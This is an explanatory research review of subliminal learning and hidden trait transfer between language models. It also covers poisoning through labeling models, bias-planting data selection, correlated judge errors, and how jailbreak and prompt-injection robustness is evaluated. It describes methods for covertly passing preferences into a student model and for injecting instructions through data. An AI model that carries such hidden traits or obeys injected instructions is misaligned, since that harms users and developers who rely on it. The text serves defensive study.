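In 2025, Cloud and others reported that removing objectionable text before training may not be enough to stop a student model from picking up its teacher's traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats part of it. The experimenters give the teacher an instruction, such as "You love owls", then have it continue sequences of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. They fine-tune the student, a fresh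 copy of the same model, on the remaining replies without the instruction, and ask it to name its favourite animal. A control student trains on numbers from a model that had no such instruction. Cloud and others also tried computer code and written-out reasoning in place of numbers, and a tendency towards harmful behaviour in place of a favourite animal.

In the replication, each student trained on 10,000 filtered examples. The effect was largest for politicians. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the student whose teacher was instructed to favour Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Qwen declined to name a favourite politician about 20 to 25% of the time before this training, and less often afterwards.

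Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers generated by teacher models that favoured those animals. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less well than numbers did.

### Why a common origin matters

An invented example shows how training on unrelated outputs can pass a trait from one model to another. A model has two adjustable parameters, a and b, which both start at 0. Its number score is a + b and its cat score is b. Raising b to 1 makes it a cat-loving teacher and also raises its number score to 1. A student that starts with a = b = 0 and trains only to match the teacher's number score raises both parameters equally, to 0.5. Its cat score is now 0.5, though its training didn't involve cats. Another student starts from a different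 base model, whose number score is also a + b but whose cat score is a − b. The same training leaves that student's cat score at 0.

Cloud and others proved a more general result. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same base parameters towards the teacher. The reasoning is short if the loss is the squared error. Let δ be the change in parameters that turned the base model into the teacher. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ, and a training step of size η moves the student by

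Δ = η Jᵀ J δ, so Δ · δ = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves in a direction opposed to δ, whatever inputs it trains on. If the models have different base parameters, they also have different matrices J, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with a common base, the guarantee covers only parameters, and a small movement towards the teacher need not produce any particular trait in the student's behaviour. This is consistent with the result for Ministral.

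Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They used small open models, mainly Pythia models with 160 million parameters, whose random starting values and training data are known. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than every control student did, and the median gain in those cases:

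| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control (%) | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting values and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, another family | 14 | 2.5 |

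The gains overstate the typical effect because they leave out the less successful runs. But chance is unlikely to explain so many successes. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 runs beat every control, and chance alone would have produced more than 229 only 5% of the time. Transfer therefore doesn't require a common origin, but it was usually much weaker between different models. Between different OLMo models, sharing training data helped more than sharing starting values.

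Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the preference. They replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began its replies with each number. These scrambled sequences kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. In the replication with Qwen, a simple classifier could hardly tell a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. Both results are possible if the bias makes some numbers slightly more common, since such a shift is hard to detect in a single sequence but can be clear across 10,000.

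### A dispute about training methods

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is too fragile to be a stable way to pass on behaviour. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and its rank limits how many independent directions those additions can take. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning.

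The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's usual prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with the same prompt. When tested without a system prompt, it did so 12.9% of the time, not far above the 8.9% baseline.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found that Nief and colleagues' comparison of ranks was flawed because it used the same step size at every rank, and low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the step size for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the most transfer. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning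 also transferred the preference strongly.

Penalising large parameter changes, a standard form of regularisation, also strengthened transfer. This is surprising because a developer might use such penalties to prevent unwanted side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that these constraints favour simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference may be a simpler way to reproduce its numbers than memorising them. For high-rank students, repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times increased transfer much less than adding new examples did.

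These results refute the claim that subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA. But Feng and colleagues reported the result for each rank at the step size that gave the most transfer, so their figures show how strong the effect can be, not what a typical developer would see. They also tested the student models with the system prompt used in training, so the objection about prompts remains unanswered.

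### Ordinary text between model families

Ordinary text may be a more realistic way than number sequences for a bias to reach an unrelated model. In what Draganov and others called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. The experimenters then remove answers that mention the country, helped by a language model told what to look for. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the remaining data can still transfer the preference between model families such as Gemma and GPT.

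Later work partly explains this. Feng and colleagues report that the filtered answers keep subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading the data. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* also recovered the topics of the biases with text embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Yet filters did not reliably remove the bias, even when their builders knew what it was. This may be because the bias is detectable only across many answers together. If so, the student would be learning from the meaning of the text, so it would not need to resemble the teacher internally.

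This is better evidence for a general risk than the number experiments, though most of it concerns simple preferences. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) studied synthetic data about agents and found that both the prompts and the model that generated the data affected which traits the student acquired. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait along chains of models, each trained on the previous one's numbers, but does not settle whether traits survive when a model learns from many sources at once. Most developers mix data from many sources, so this question matters more to them than the results for a single teacher.

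### Looking for an unknown trait

Egan and colleagues point out that earlier ways to prevent subliminal learning require knowing the teacher's trait. One such method adds the teacher's instruction to the student's training examples. Their own method assumes that if one teacher wrote several datasets about different tasks, its trait should change the student in much the same way each time, while the skills the student learns should vary.

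Suppose fine-tuning a base model on three such datasets moves it by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a useful skill. The average is 1 for the trait and 5 for the skill, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variance is 0.02 for the trait and 6 for the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out. The full method treats all directions together by multiplying the average change by the inverse of the covariance matrix.

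An engineer can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see what it does, and remove it if it is unwelcome. In tests with animal preferences and seven new kinds of task, removing the change suppressed the preference with almost no effect on task performance. But the calculation returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone still has to interpret the result. The method also needs several varied datasets from the same teacher, which a developer who buys mixed data may not have.

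Developers could also screen the text. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) tested whether language models without post-training could recognise answers from a model with a secret instruction to cause harm. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, an OLMo base model scored 0.94 on answers from the OLMo family, and a Qwen base model scored 0.82 on the same answers. A post-trained Qwen model did much worse, even though it was given the actual instructions.

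### Models that choose and label the data

Large models also filter web pages, write captions for images and judge which of two answers is better. A small model trained on the results can pick up the large model's mistakes, even if the large model wrote none of the training text.

The pattern of mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose a large model labels a million animal photographs and gets 5% wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, most labels for each kind of animal are still correct, and a student can learn to recognise them all. If the wrong 5% are instead all the huskies, labelled as wolves, the student learns that huskies are wolves. A faulty filter can be even harder to notice, because the data it keeps may contain no errors. If it discards pages in a particular dialect, for example, a small model trained on the remaining pages will handle that dialect badly.

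An attacker could poison a small model's training data by targeting the large model that labels it. Pulfer and colleagues found that altered pictures can make a model such as PaliGemma write false captions. If a developer used such a model to caption a training set, an altered picture would enter the set with a false caption, and the attacker would not need access to the labels. The experiment shows only that the caption can be wrong. The effect on a small model trained on this data would depend on how many such images the developer collected.

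Selection alone can also pass on a bias. Aden-Ali and others demonstrated this in 2026 with logit-linear selection, which Feng and colleagues repeated. The method starts from an existing collection of preference pairs, each with a prompt p, a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. If π is the probability that the teacher assigns to an answer and s is an instruction such as "You really love owls", each pair gets the score

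w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)].

Suppose both answers have a probability of 0.001 without the instruction, and the instruction doubles the probability of the preferred one. Then w = log 2, or about 0.69. If it doubles the probability of the rejected answer instead, w is about −0.69. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores, and the student trains to make their preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.

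Feng and colleagues applied this to public datasets, including one from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, from which they kept the top 5% of pairs with positive scores. With suitable settings, student models trained on the selected pairs became more likely to include owls in their stories. No answers had been altered or added, so a search for planted text would have found nothing.

In these runs, the same OLMo model was teacher, scorer and student. But Tang and colleagues report that Aden-Ali and others also transferred preferences between model families, so selection could pass a preference to a model with different weights. The pairs in the experiments were chosen specifically to convey a bias. An ordinary quality filter with a slight bias would favor such pairs much less strongly, and its effect could be far smaller.

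Errors that language models make when judging other models are easier to measure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

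Suppose a judge is 80% accurate and a student 70%, and both are wrong on 15% of questions. Then both are right on 65%. If they choose the same wrong answer on a third of their shared failures, the judge marks 65% + 5% = 70% of the student's answers as correct, which happens to match the student's true accuracy. If they agree on 60% of those failures, the figure is 65% + 9% = 74%. A developer who uses such a judge to filter synthetic data would keep the mistakes that the two models share.

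### When different systems reject the same person

Systems can also fail together when none of them learned from another. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from agriculture, where one disease can destroy a region's crops if every farmer grows the same variety. They proved that monoculture can make decisions worse overall even when no such shock occurs, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives when a single decision-maker uses it.

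Suppose three employers use screening systems that each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If the errors are independent, a suitable person who applies to all three has a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of being rejected by all of them. If the systems always make the same errors, the chance is 10%. With three worse systems that each wrongly reject 15% of suitable applicants, the chance is only about 0.34% if the errors are independent.

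In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022) defined outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same individuals or groups get negative outcomes from every decision-maker. They proposed that sharing components, such as training data or a pretrained model, would increase it. In their tests, sharing training data reliably increased it. The results for sharing a foundation model were mixed and depended significantly on how developers adapted the model.

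*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use the same résumé-screening service, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own.

Employers may get less variety than they expect from using a different model. Kim and colleagues compared 349 language models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another 14,042. When two models in the first group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second group, the figures were about 60% and 33%. Models with the same developer or base design agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar errors even after the researchers accounted for both factors.

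Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so capable models may choose them for the same reason people do. If the answer key had mistakes, two models that both gave the right answer would also count as sharing an error. The results are good evidence that a second model is an imperfect check on the first, but weaker evidence that a common foundation model causes the shared errors.

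Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked them at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, since every firm would interview the same people. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable, so these are not rates of wrongful rejection.

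*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes an applicant more likely to be rejected by every employer. One reason for doubt is that employers have jobs to fill. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so 30 applicants went without a job however the firms ranked them. Those who were hired got jobs at firms they preferred more when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. Firms hired the best candidates when each used a recent model from a different company, which suggests that accuracy can outweigh variety. Monoculture may still be unfair to someone whom the same faulty model rejects in repeated job searches.

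### A model with no large relative

A small model inherits nothing from a large one if it is trained from scratch on data that no large model generated, selected or labelled. For example, a factory might train a network from random parameters on pictures from its own cameras, labelled by its own inspectors. The network may make some of the same mistakes as other systems because some defects are hard to see, but a foundation model would not be the cause. Developers can fail to meet this condition without knowing it, because recent web data may include text that a language model wrote, and someone may have used a model to filter a dataset before selling it.

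A network that shares no weights with a large pretrained model can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which researchers found in networks trained from scratch long before foundation models existed. Pretrained models may make such a network easier to attack, even though they don't change the network itself. An attacker could use one to write attack code, look for flaws in the software around the network, or produce convincing false images. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare how well similar attackers do against the same network with and without such tools.

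## Why is robustness harder to define and measure in a general-purpose model?

An engineer can test a factory's defect detector by altering labelled photographs, within a limit on how far each pixel may change, and counting the wrong answers. A language model that answers whatever people type has no obvious equivalent of the labels, the pixel limit or the error count. Researchers disagree about which inputs count as attacks and which replies count as failures. When an attack fails, they often can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack was weak.

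Two position papers discuss these difficulties at length. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compares the old threat models with the new ones and proposes remedies. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers six areas of research. Neither paper reports new experiments, so the strength of their claims depends on the studies they cite.

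### From a pixel budget to any text

The older limit on changes to an image, say eight brightness steps per pixel, ensured that the correct label stayed the same. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and the classifier's new label would be correct. Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks have no such limit because a model should never give usable instructions for making a bomb, whatever the user has typed. Researchers therefore usually count any text that produces such instructions as a successful attack.

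This is realistic, but it removes a basis for comparison. Researchers can compare two attacks on image classifiers at the same ε, whereas one attack on a language model may be a short sentence and another a long conversation. Some inputs also meet the definition without revealing a weakness. A user who asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence may well get harmful text, but has found nothing the developer needs to fix.

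The condition f(x') ≠ f(x) is no more useful here than it was for encoders, because changing one word of a request usually changes the reply. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different replies. The output is therefore a probability distribution over replies, and what matters is how often a bad one occurs. If a prompt gets a harmful reply once in a thousand tries, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly miss the problem, while an attacker who tries it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

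Someone also has to decide which replies are bad. People from different backgrounds disagree about what is harmful, and some replies are neither refusals nor real help, such as those that agree to the request but give useless instructions.

Searching for attacks is also harder in text than in images, because words can't be changed by small amounts. The gradient shows an attacker whether to make each pixel slightly brighter or darker, but there is no word a small step from "cat" in the direction of "dog". The number of possible texts is not the obstacle. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, while a photograph with 150,528 values, each free to move by up to eight steps in either direction, has about 10¹⁸⁵⁰⁰⁰ allowed versions, which attackers search easily. The search also needs a number to increase, and harm has no formula, so researchers have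 to optimise a stand-in for it. When the two position papers first appeared, people working by hand still found better attacks than automated methods did.

Finally, the older tests used a fixed network that other researchers could download. A commercial language model is part of a system that may include filters and tools, and the company can change any of these without notice. Schwinn and colleagues describe attacks that worked on several companies' models until updates stopped them. Outsiders could not tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had merely blocked those particular attacks. (The training data may also contain the test questions, a problem that broad pretraining had already caused for image benchmarks.)

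### Instructions that arrive as data

Training sets a classifier's task, and its input is only data. An attacker can make a digit classifier mislabel a digit but can't make it perform a different task. A language model, however, receives its task as text. When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens, which makes prompt injection possible.

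In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel. They compare it with the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a box meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command separately from the text the user types. Developers can mark the source of each piece of text in a language model's input, but the model has to learn from examples to respect the marks, and may fail to. Complete separation would also make the model less useful, because people sometimes want an assistant to follow the instructions in a document.

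In prompt injection, as in earlier attacks that put stickers on road signs to mislead cars, the attacker targets someone else's system by altering what it reads. But prompt injection can also change the task itself. An attacker can make a digit classifier give one of nine wrong answers, but might make an assistant with access to email and files send a message or delete a document.

Success is often easier to define for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because a tester can check whether the model sent the message. Some test environments measure this precisely. But Rando and colleagues point out that realistic environments are expensive to build, and that testers often cannot see the intermediate steps when a model calls several tools in a row. Their summary table lists defining success among the difficulties of prompt injection, although their discussion suggests that it is one of the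 smaller ones.

### The old threat model as a formula

Schwinn and colleagues start from a general definition. Let f be the model, x an input, C(x) the set of altered versions that the attacker may use, and d_out a measure of how far two outputs differ. The worst the attacker can do is

δ*(x) = max over x' in C(x) of d_out(f(x), f(x')).

For an image classifier, all the parts are clear. C(x) is the set of images within ε of x, and d_out is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. As in adversarial training, computing the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, but researchers can bound it from both sides. An attack gives a lower bound, because the maximum is at least as large as any change the attack produces, and a certificate gives an upper bound by proving that no allowed input can produce a larger change.

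With a language model, f turns text of any length into a distribution over replies, and C(x) can include any text. There is also no accepted d_out. Counting changed words won't work, because a more polite refusal may be harmless yet share few words with the original, while moving the decimal point in a drug dose changes a single character and could hurt a patient. Even a perfect d_out would suit jailbreaks poorly, because the formula measures change from the original output, and a dangerous reply is dangerous whatever the model would otherwise have written.

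### A decade of flawed tests

Defences that looked strong against fixed tests often failed against attackers who adapted to the defence. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 such defences published at leading machine learning conferences, many of which failed under standard attacks that already existed at the time. They blame this on researchers focusing on better benchmark scores at the expense of careful evaluation.

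Some researchers expect work on language models to repeat the mistakes made with image classifiers, and expect fewer of those mistakes to be corrected. Other researchers exposed the earlier failures by retesting published defences, which took little compute because the classifiers were small. Testing a language model takes far more compute, and the work is slow because automated attacks are weak, so flawed defences may go unchallenged.

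Researchers have also lost a useful check on their tests. If an attacker may change an image without limit, the attack should always succeed, since the attacker can swap in a different picture. If a defence still appears to hold, that suggests that the test is faulty. Attacks on language models already have no limit on how much they change the input, and they often fail anyway, so a failed attack no longer reveals a faulty test.

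Schwinn and colleagues propose studying smaller problems with results that are easy to check. They suggest testing one kind of harm at a time, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Existing benchmarks mix different concerns in one score. Some count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even for models that were never designed to avoid it, so a low score may reflect a design choice rather than a weakness under attack.

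Another suggestion restores the missing check on whether an attack is strong enough. A developer trains a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. The tester knows that a successful input exists, so an attack that fails to extract the key must be too weak, and no one has to judge whether a reply is harmful. Schwinn and colleagues also want shared leaderboards, more work on open models, and access to fixed versions of commercial ones. They regard the computing power and effort an attack needs as part of the threat model.

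Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection to testing on small problems, which is that the results may not reflect real threats. Some image classifiers that resisted small pixel changes failed when the colours or the weather changed. People have also found weaknesses in language models that automated attacks missed. A search method that can find a hidden key may also work poorly against ordinary safety training, which has no single secret input. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present the small problems as an addition to realistic testing, and do not ask every study to adopt them.

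### Six areas, seven difficulties

Rando and colleagues check six areas of research for seven difficulties, such as defining success, limiting the attacker and reproducing results. Their table lists all seven for poisoning, six each for jailbreaks, prompt injection and unlearning, and three for membership inference, which means finding out whether particular data were used in training.

In the remaining area, some researchers want to release models whose dangerous abilities stay out of reach even if an attacker fine-tunes them. Older threat models excluded this kind of attack, since anyone can fine-tune a classifier until it gives wrong answers. But an attacker who wants dangerous information from a language model may not care if fine-tuning damages the model's other abilities. The tester then has to search over changes to the parameters as well as the input, and there are often about a thousand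 times as many parameters to change.

Membership inference and unlearning are harder to define for a general-purpose model because it is unclear what counts as one piece of data. A model may be able to summarize the plot of a Harry Potter novel because it was trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles, so an accurate summary does not prove that the novel was in the training data. Unlearning used to mean removing the effect of one example, and an engineer could check the result against a model retrained without that example. Now developers may want to remove what helps someone make a biological weapon but keep the rest of virology, and no list of training examples separates the two.

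Rando and colleagues argue that rigorous poisoning experiments are infeasible with leading models because one training run can cost millions of dollars. Souly and colleagues partly address this problem with smaller training runs, but applying their result to the largest models still requires extrapolation.

Some researchers think that jailbreaks should be an easier problem than adversarial images. An image classifier should output "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but never for a picture of a cat, so the right output depends on the input. Instructions for making explosives, they argue, are wrong in every context. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, so it may be impossible to identify any single reply as forbidden.

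### Where the two papers differ

The two papers agree that the new problems lack clear definitions, that results are hard to repeat because commercial systems change, and that researchers should isolate smaller problems. Schwinn and colleagues say the papers reached these views independently, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both papers rely on many of the same earlier studies. For example, they cite the same work for the claim that human attackers outperform automated attacks.

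Schwinn and colleagues attribute most of the past lack of progress to poor research practice, while Rando and colleagues also criticise the evaluations but emphasise that the problems themselves have become harder. For image classifiers, researchers agreed on threat models, standard attacks and public leaderboards, yet resistance to small pixel changes remained an open problem. This suggests that better tests may stop researchers from mistaking a weak defence for a strong one without helping them much to build better defences.

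Rando and colleagues also distinguish research that warns of real vulnerabilities from research that seeks scientific understanding, and want each paper to state which it is. They accept that showing someone can manipulate a widely used model may be valuable even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already given more than one reason to study robustness, including defending against real attackers and measuring progress separately from ordinary accuracy.

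Researchers also differ on filters. Schwinn and colleagues see them as an opportunity because a program can check a language model's reply for harmful content, whereas a classifier outputs only a label. Rando and colleagues accept that filters protect users, but warn that a complicated, secret system is harder for outsiders to test. Both can be right, since a filter may reduce harm while making the remaining harm harder to measure.

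Rando and colleagues first released their paper as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and the version for a 2026 conference has a blunter title. They argue that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved, but accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average. The text therefore does not quite support the claim that there has been no progress.

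### What a judge's mistakes do to a result

Since people cannot read every reply in a large test, researchers often ask another language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies in which such judges were only slightly better than guessing. Even a judge that seems accurate can badly distort the result when few attacks really succeed.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 attempts and 2% of them, or 20, truly succeed. The judge recognises all 20 but also wrongly reports a success in 3% of the 980 failures, which adds about 29. The measured rate is then

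(20 + 0.03 × 980) / 1,000 = 4.94%,

or about 4.9%. This is almost two and a half times the true rate, and about 60% of the reported successes are false.

The same judge can make an improvement look smaller than it is. If a new defence halves the true rate to 1%, the measured rate falls by only about a fifth, to about 4.0%. A perfect defence would still appear to let through 3% of attacks. The effect is much smaller when attacks often work. For example, a true rate of 50% would be measured as 51.5%.

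If the judge never misses a success and its false positive rate is q, a measured rate m corresponds to a true rate of (m − q)/(1 − q). With the numbers above, this gives 2%. But q may vary between models, for example because one model writes long refusals that repeat parts of the request. If the judge's false positive rate for that model is 4% and the tester assumes 3%, the corrected estimate is 3% instead of 2%. Checking the roughly 50 reported successes by hand would be safer, though Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise cannot always tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

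Harmful replies that the judge misses are harder to find, and they can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful and the judge flags 80 of them. A developer then adds a filter based on the same model as the judge, and it blocks exactly those 80. The measured number of successful attacks falls to zero, although 20 harmful replies still get through. Rando and colleagues warn about this kind of overlap, which resembles the earlier problem of judges that share mistakes with the models they assess.

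### Tests written for one task

Researchers have responded to the vagueness in opposite ways. The survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) widens the definition. Its formula adds the loss on ordinary inputs, α times the loss on altered inputs, and β times the difference between the two results. The definition covers so much, including long prompts and invented facts, that a robust model is hard to distinguish from a good one.

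The ranking of models can also depend on the weights. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.0 on ordinary inputs and 2.0 on altered ones, while model B has a loss of 1.4 on both. If β is 0 and α is 1, the total is 3.0 for A and 2.8 for B, so B is better. Lowering α to 0.5 while keeping β at 0 makes A better, with a total of 2.0 against 2.1 for B.

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) narrow the question to one task. They examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found that 31.4% had no robustness assessment. The most common evidence was similar performance on several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models, but this is weak evidence if it is unclear how the datasets differ. Only 9.8% were tested on data from an outside site, and 5.9% on deliberately shifted data.

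One proposal is for developers to first write a specification that lists the conditions under which the system must keep working. An example specification for a pharmacy chatbot includes conversations of up to 12 turns, spelling mistakes, missing patient information, drug interactions and questions about drugs that do not exist. It also requires the chatbot to refuse requests for prescription drugs, so a tester can judge its response to such a request without a general theory of harm.

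The approach also changes how testers generate inputs. A test based on a simple threat model might allow any change to a patient's record up to a set number of characters, including many changes that would never occur. A test based on priorities would use likely typing errors and confusions between similar drugs. For a brain scan, it would use common scanner faults instead of every small change in pixel values.

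*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight types of medical image, using 40 kinds of alteration, 28 of them specific to medicine. When the models answered questions about altered images without further training, the medical models' performance fell by less than 20%, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that has since had successors. Among models that outline structures in an image, those fine-tuned with LoRA lost nearly twice as much performance as those that were fully fine-tuned.

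*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) uses an even narrower test, which measures only whether an encoder's features for a tissue image reflect the type of cancer more than the hospital the image came from. For each image, its robustness index compares these two influences among the 50 images with the closest features, and a value above 1 means that the cancer type has more influence. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models tested in that paper passed, and that a later study of 20 models by other researchers found none fully robust. The test gives a hospital a clear answer about one kind of shift, but it doesn't measure robustness to attackers or unusual patients.

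Specifications also depend on judgement. In their preprint, Xian and colleagues required an example brain-scan system to handle data from the ten leading scanner makers, but the published version requires only four. Either requirement could be reasonable, but only the preprint's would cover a hospital that uses the fifth maker's scanner. The preprint recommends seeking agreement from the research community and considering the intended users.

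Even tests designed for medicine use data that do not always match the structure and completeness of routine clinical records, according to the review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*. A larger limitation is that attackers can look for inputs the tests left out. Testing a chatbot on a hundred ordinary paraphrases shows how it will handle most customers, but an attacker needs to find only one untested paraphrase that defeats it.

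### Proving a limit on the damage

A certificate avoids this problem by covering every input within a stated limit. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive such certificates for safety detectors, programs that decide whether a request is harmful. Their method applies to detectors that classify many randomly changed copies of a request and average the results.

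The simplest version hides each token with probability β before the detector reads the request. Suppose the detector's average score for a harmful request is p, where 1 means certainly harmful, and an attacker replaces d tokens. All d replacements are hidden with probability βᵈ, and in those cases the altered request looks exactly like the original with the same tokens hidden. At worst, the detector gives a score of 0 in every other case. The average score for the altered request is therefore at least

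p − (1 − βᵈ).

If p is 0.98, β is 0.9 and the detector flags anything above 0.5, the guarantee holds for up to six replaced tokens, because the bound is about 0.51 for six and 0.46 for seven. But the detector then reads only a tenth of the request's tokens, which may be too few to recognise a harmful request. If β is 0.5, the detector reads half the tokens, but the bound for even one replacement is 0.48, so there is no guarantee.

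For their main results, Chen, Wei and colleagues randomly replaced tokens instead of hiding them. On a standard collection of harmful requests, they certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. When the attacker could change tokens only in a fixed region added to the request, they certified a detector based on Llama-3-8B against an average of 6.41.

These guarantees cover even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the limit is very small for an attacker who can rewrite the whole request. They also cover only the detector's decision, not what the language model writes. Chen, Wei and colleagues prove that no stronger guarantee can be derived from the average score alone, so a stronger one would need more information about how the detector behaves.

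### NIST's two taxonomies

NIST's 2025 report classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. Predictive systems choose a label or estimate a number, while generative ones produce content such as text or images. According to Cisco, which helped write the report, the previous edition concentrated on predictive AI and covered attacks on generative AI only in a preliminary way.

NIST classifies attacks on predictive and generative AI in much the same way. In both halves, it groups attackers' goals by roughly the three security aims that Jia and colleagues used, with privacy in place of confidentiality. Both halves include poisoning and backdoors, and Vassilev and colleagues state that many attacks on predictive systems also apply to generative ones. For generative AI, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system.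 Prompt injection also appears only in the generative half, and attackers can use it for all four goals.

The boundary depends partly on how attacks are named. The report's introduction lists evasion attacks, such as adversarial examples, only for predictive AI, but NIST's own summary lists them for both predictive and generative AI. A jailbreak could reasonably count as evasion, since it is also an input designed to produce a wrong output. NIST has also acknowledged an error on the page where the report's index of attacks begins, so small differences between the two lists deserve little weight.

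The split only weakly supports the idea that pretrained models need their own field, because it divides systems by what they produce, not by how developers built them. A photo sorter based on CLIP is predictive, although it depends on a foundation model and inherits some of its weaknesses. A small language model trained from scratch to follow instructions would count as generative and could be open to prompt injection, even though it isn't built on a larger model. Vassilev and colleagues also note that people can use generative models for predictive tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable.

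Vassilev and colleagues repeat two familiar arguments, that several organisations share the work and that one model's weaknesses can reach many applications. The added goal of misuse is also linked to pretraining, because a foundation model can acquire dangerous abilities from its broad training data, which developers then have to restrict. A digit classifier has no such abilities for an attacker to unlock.

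## Does a larger model resist attack better?

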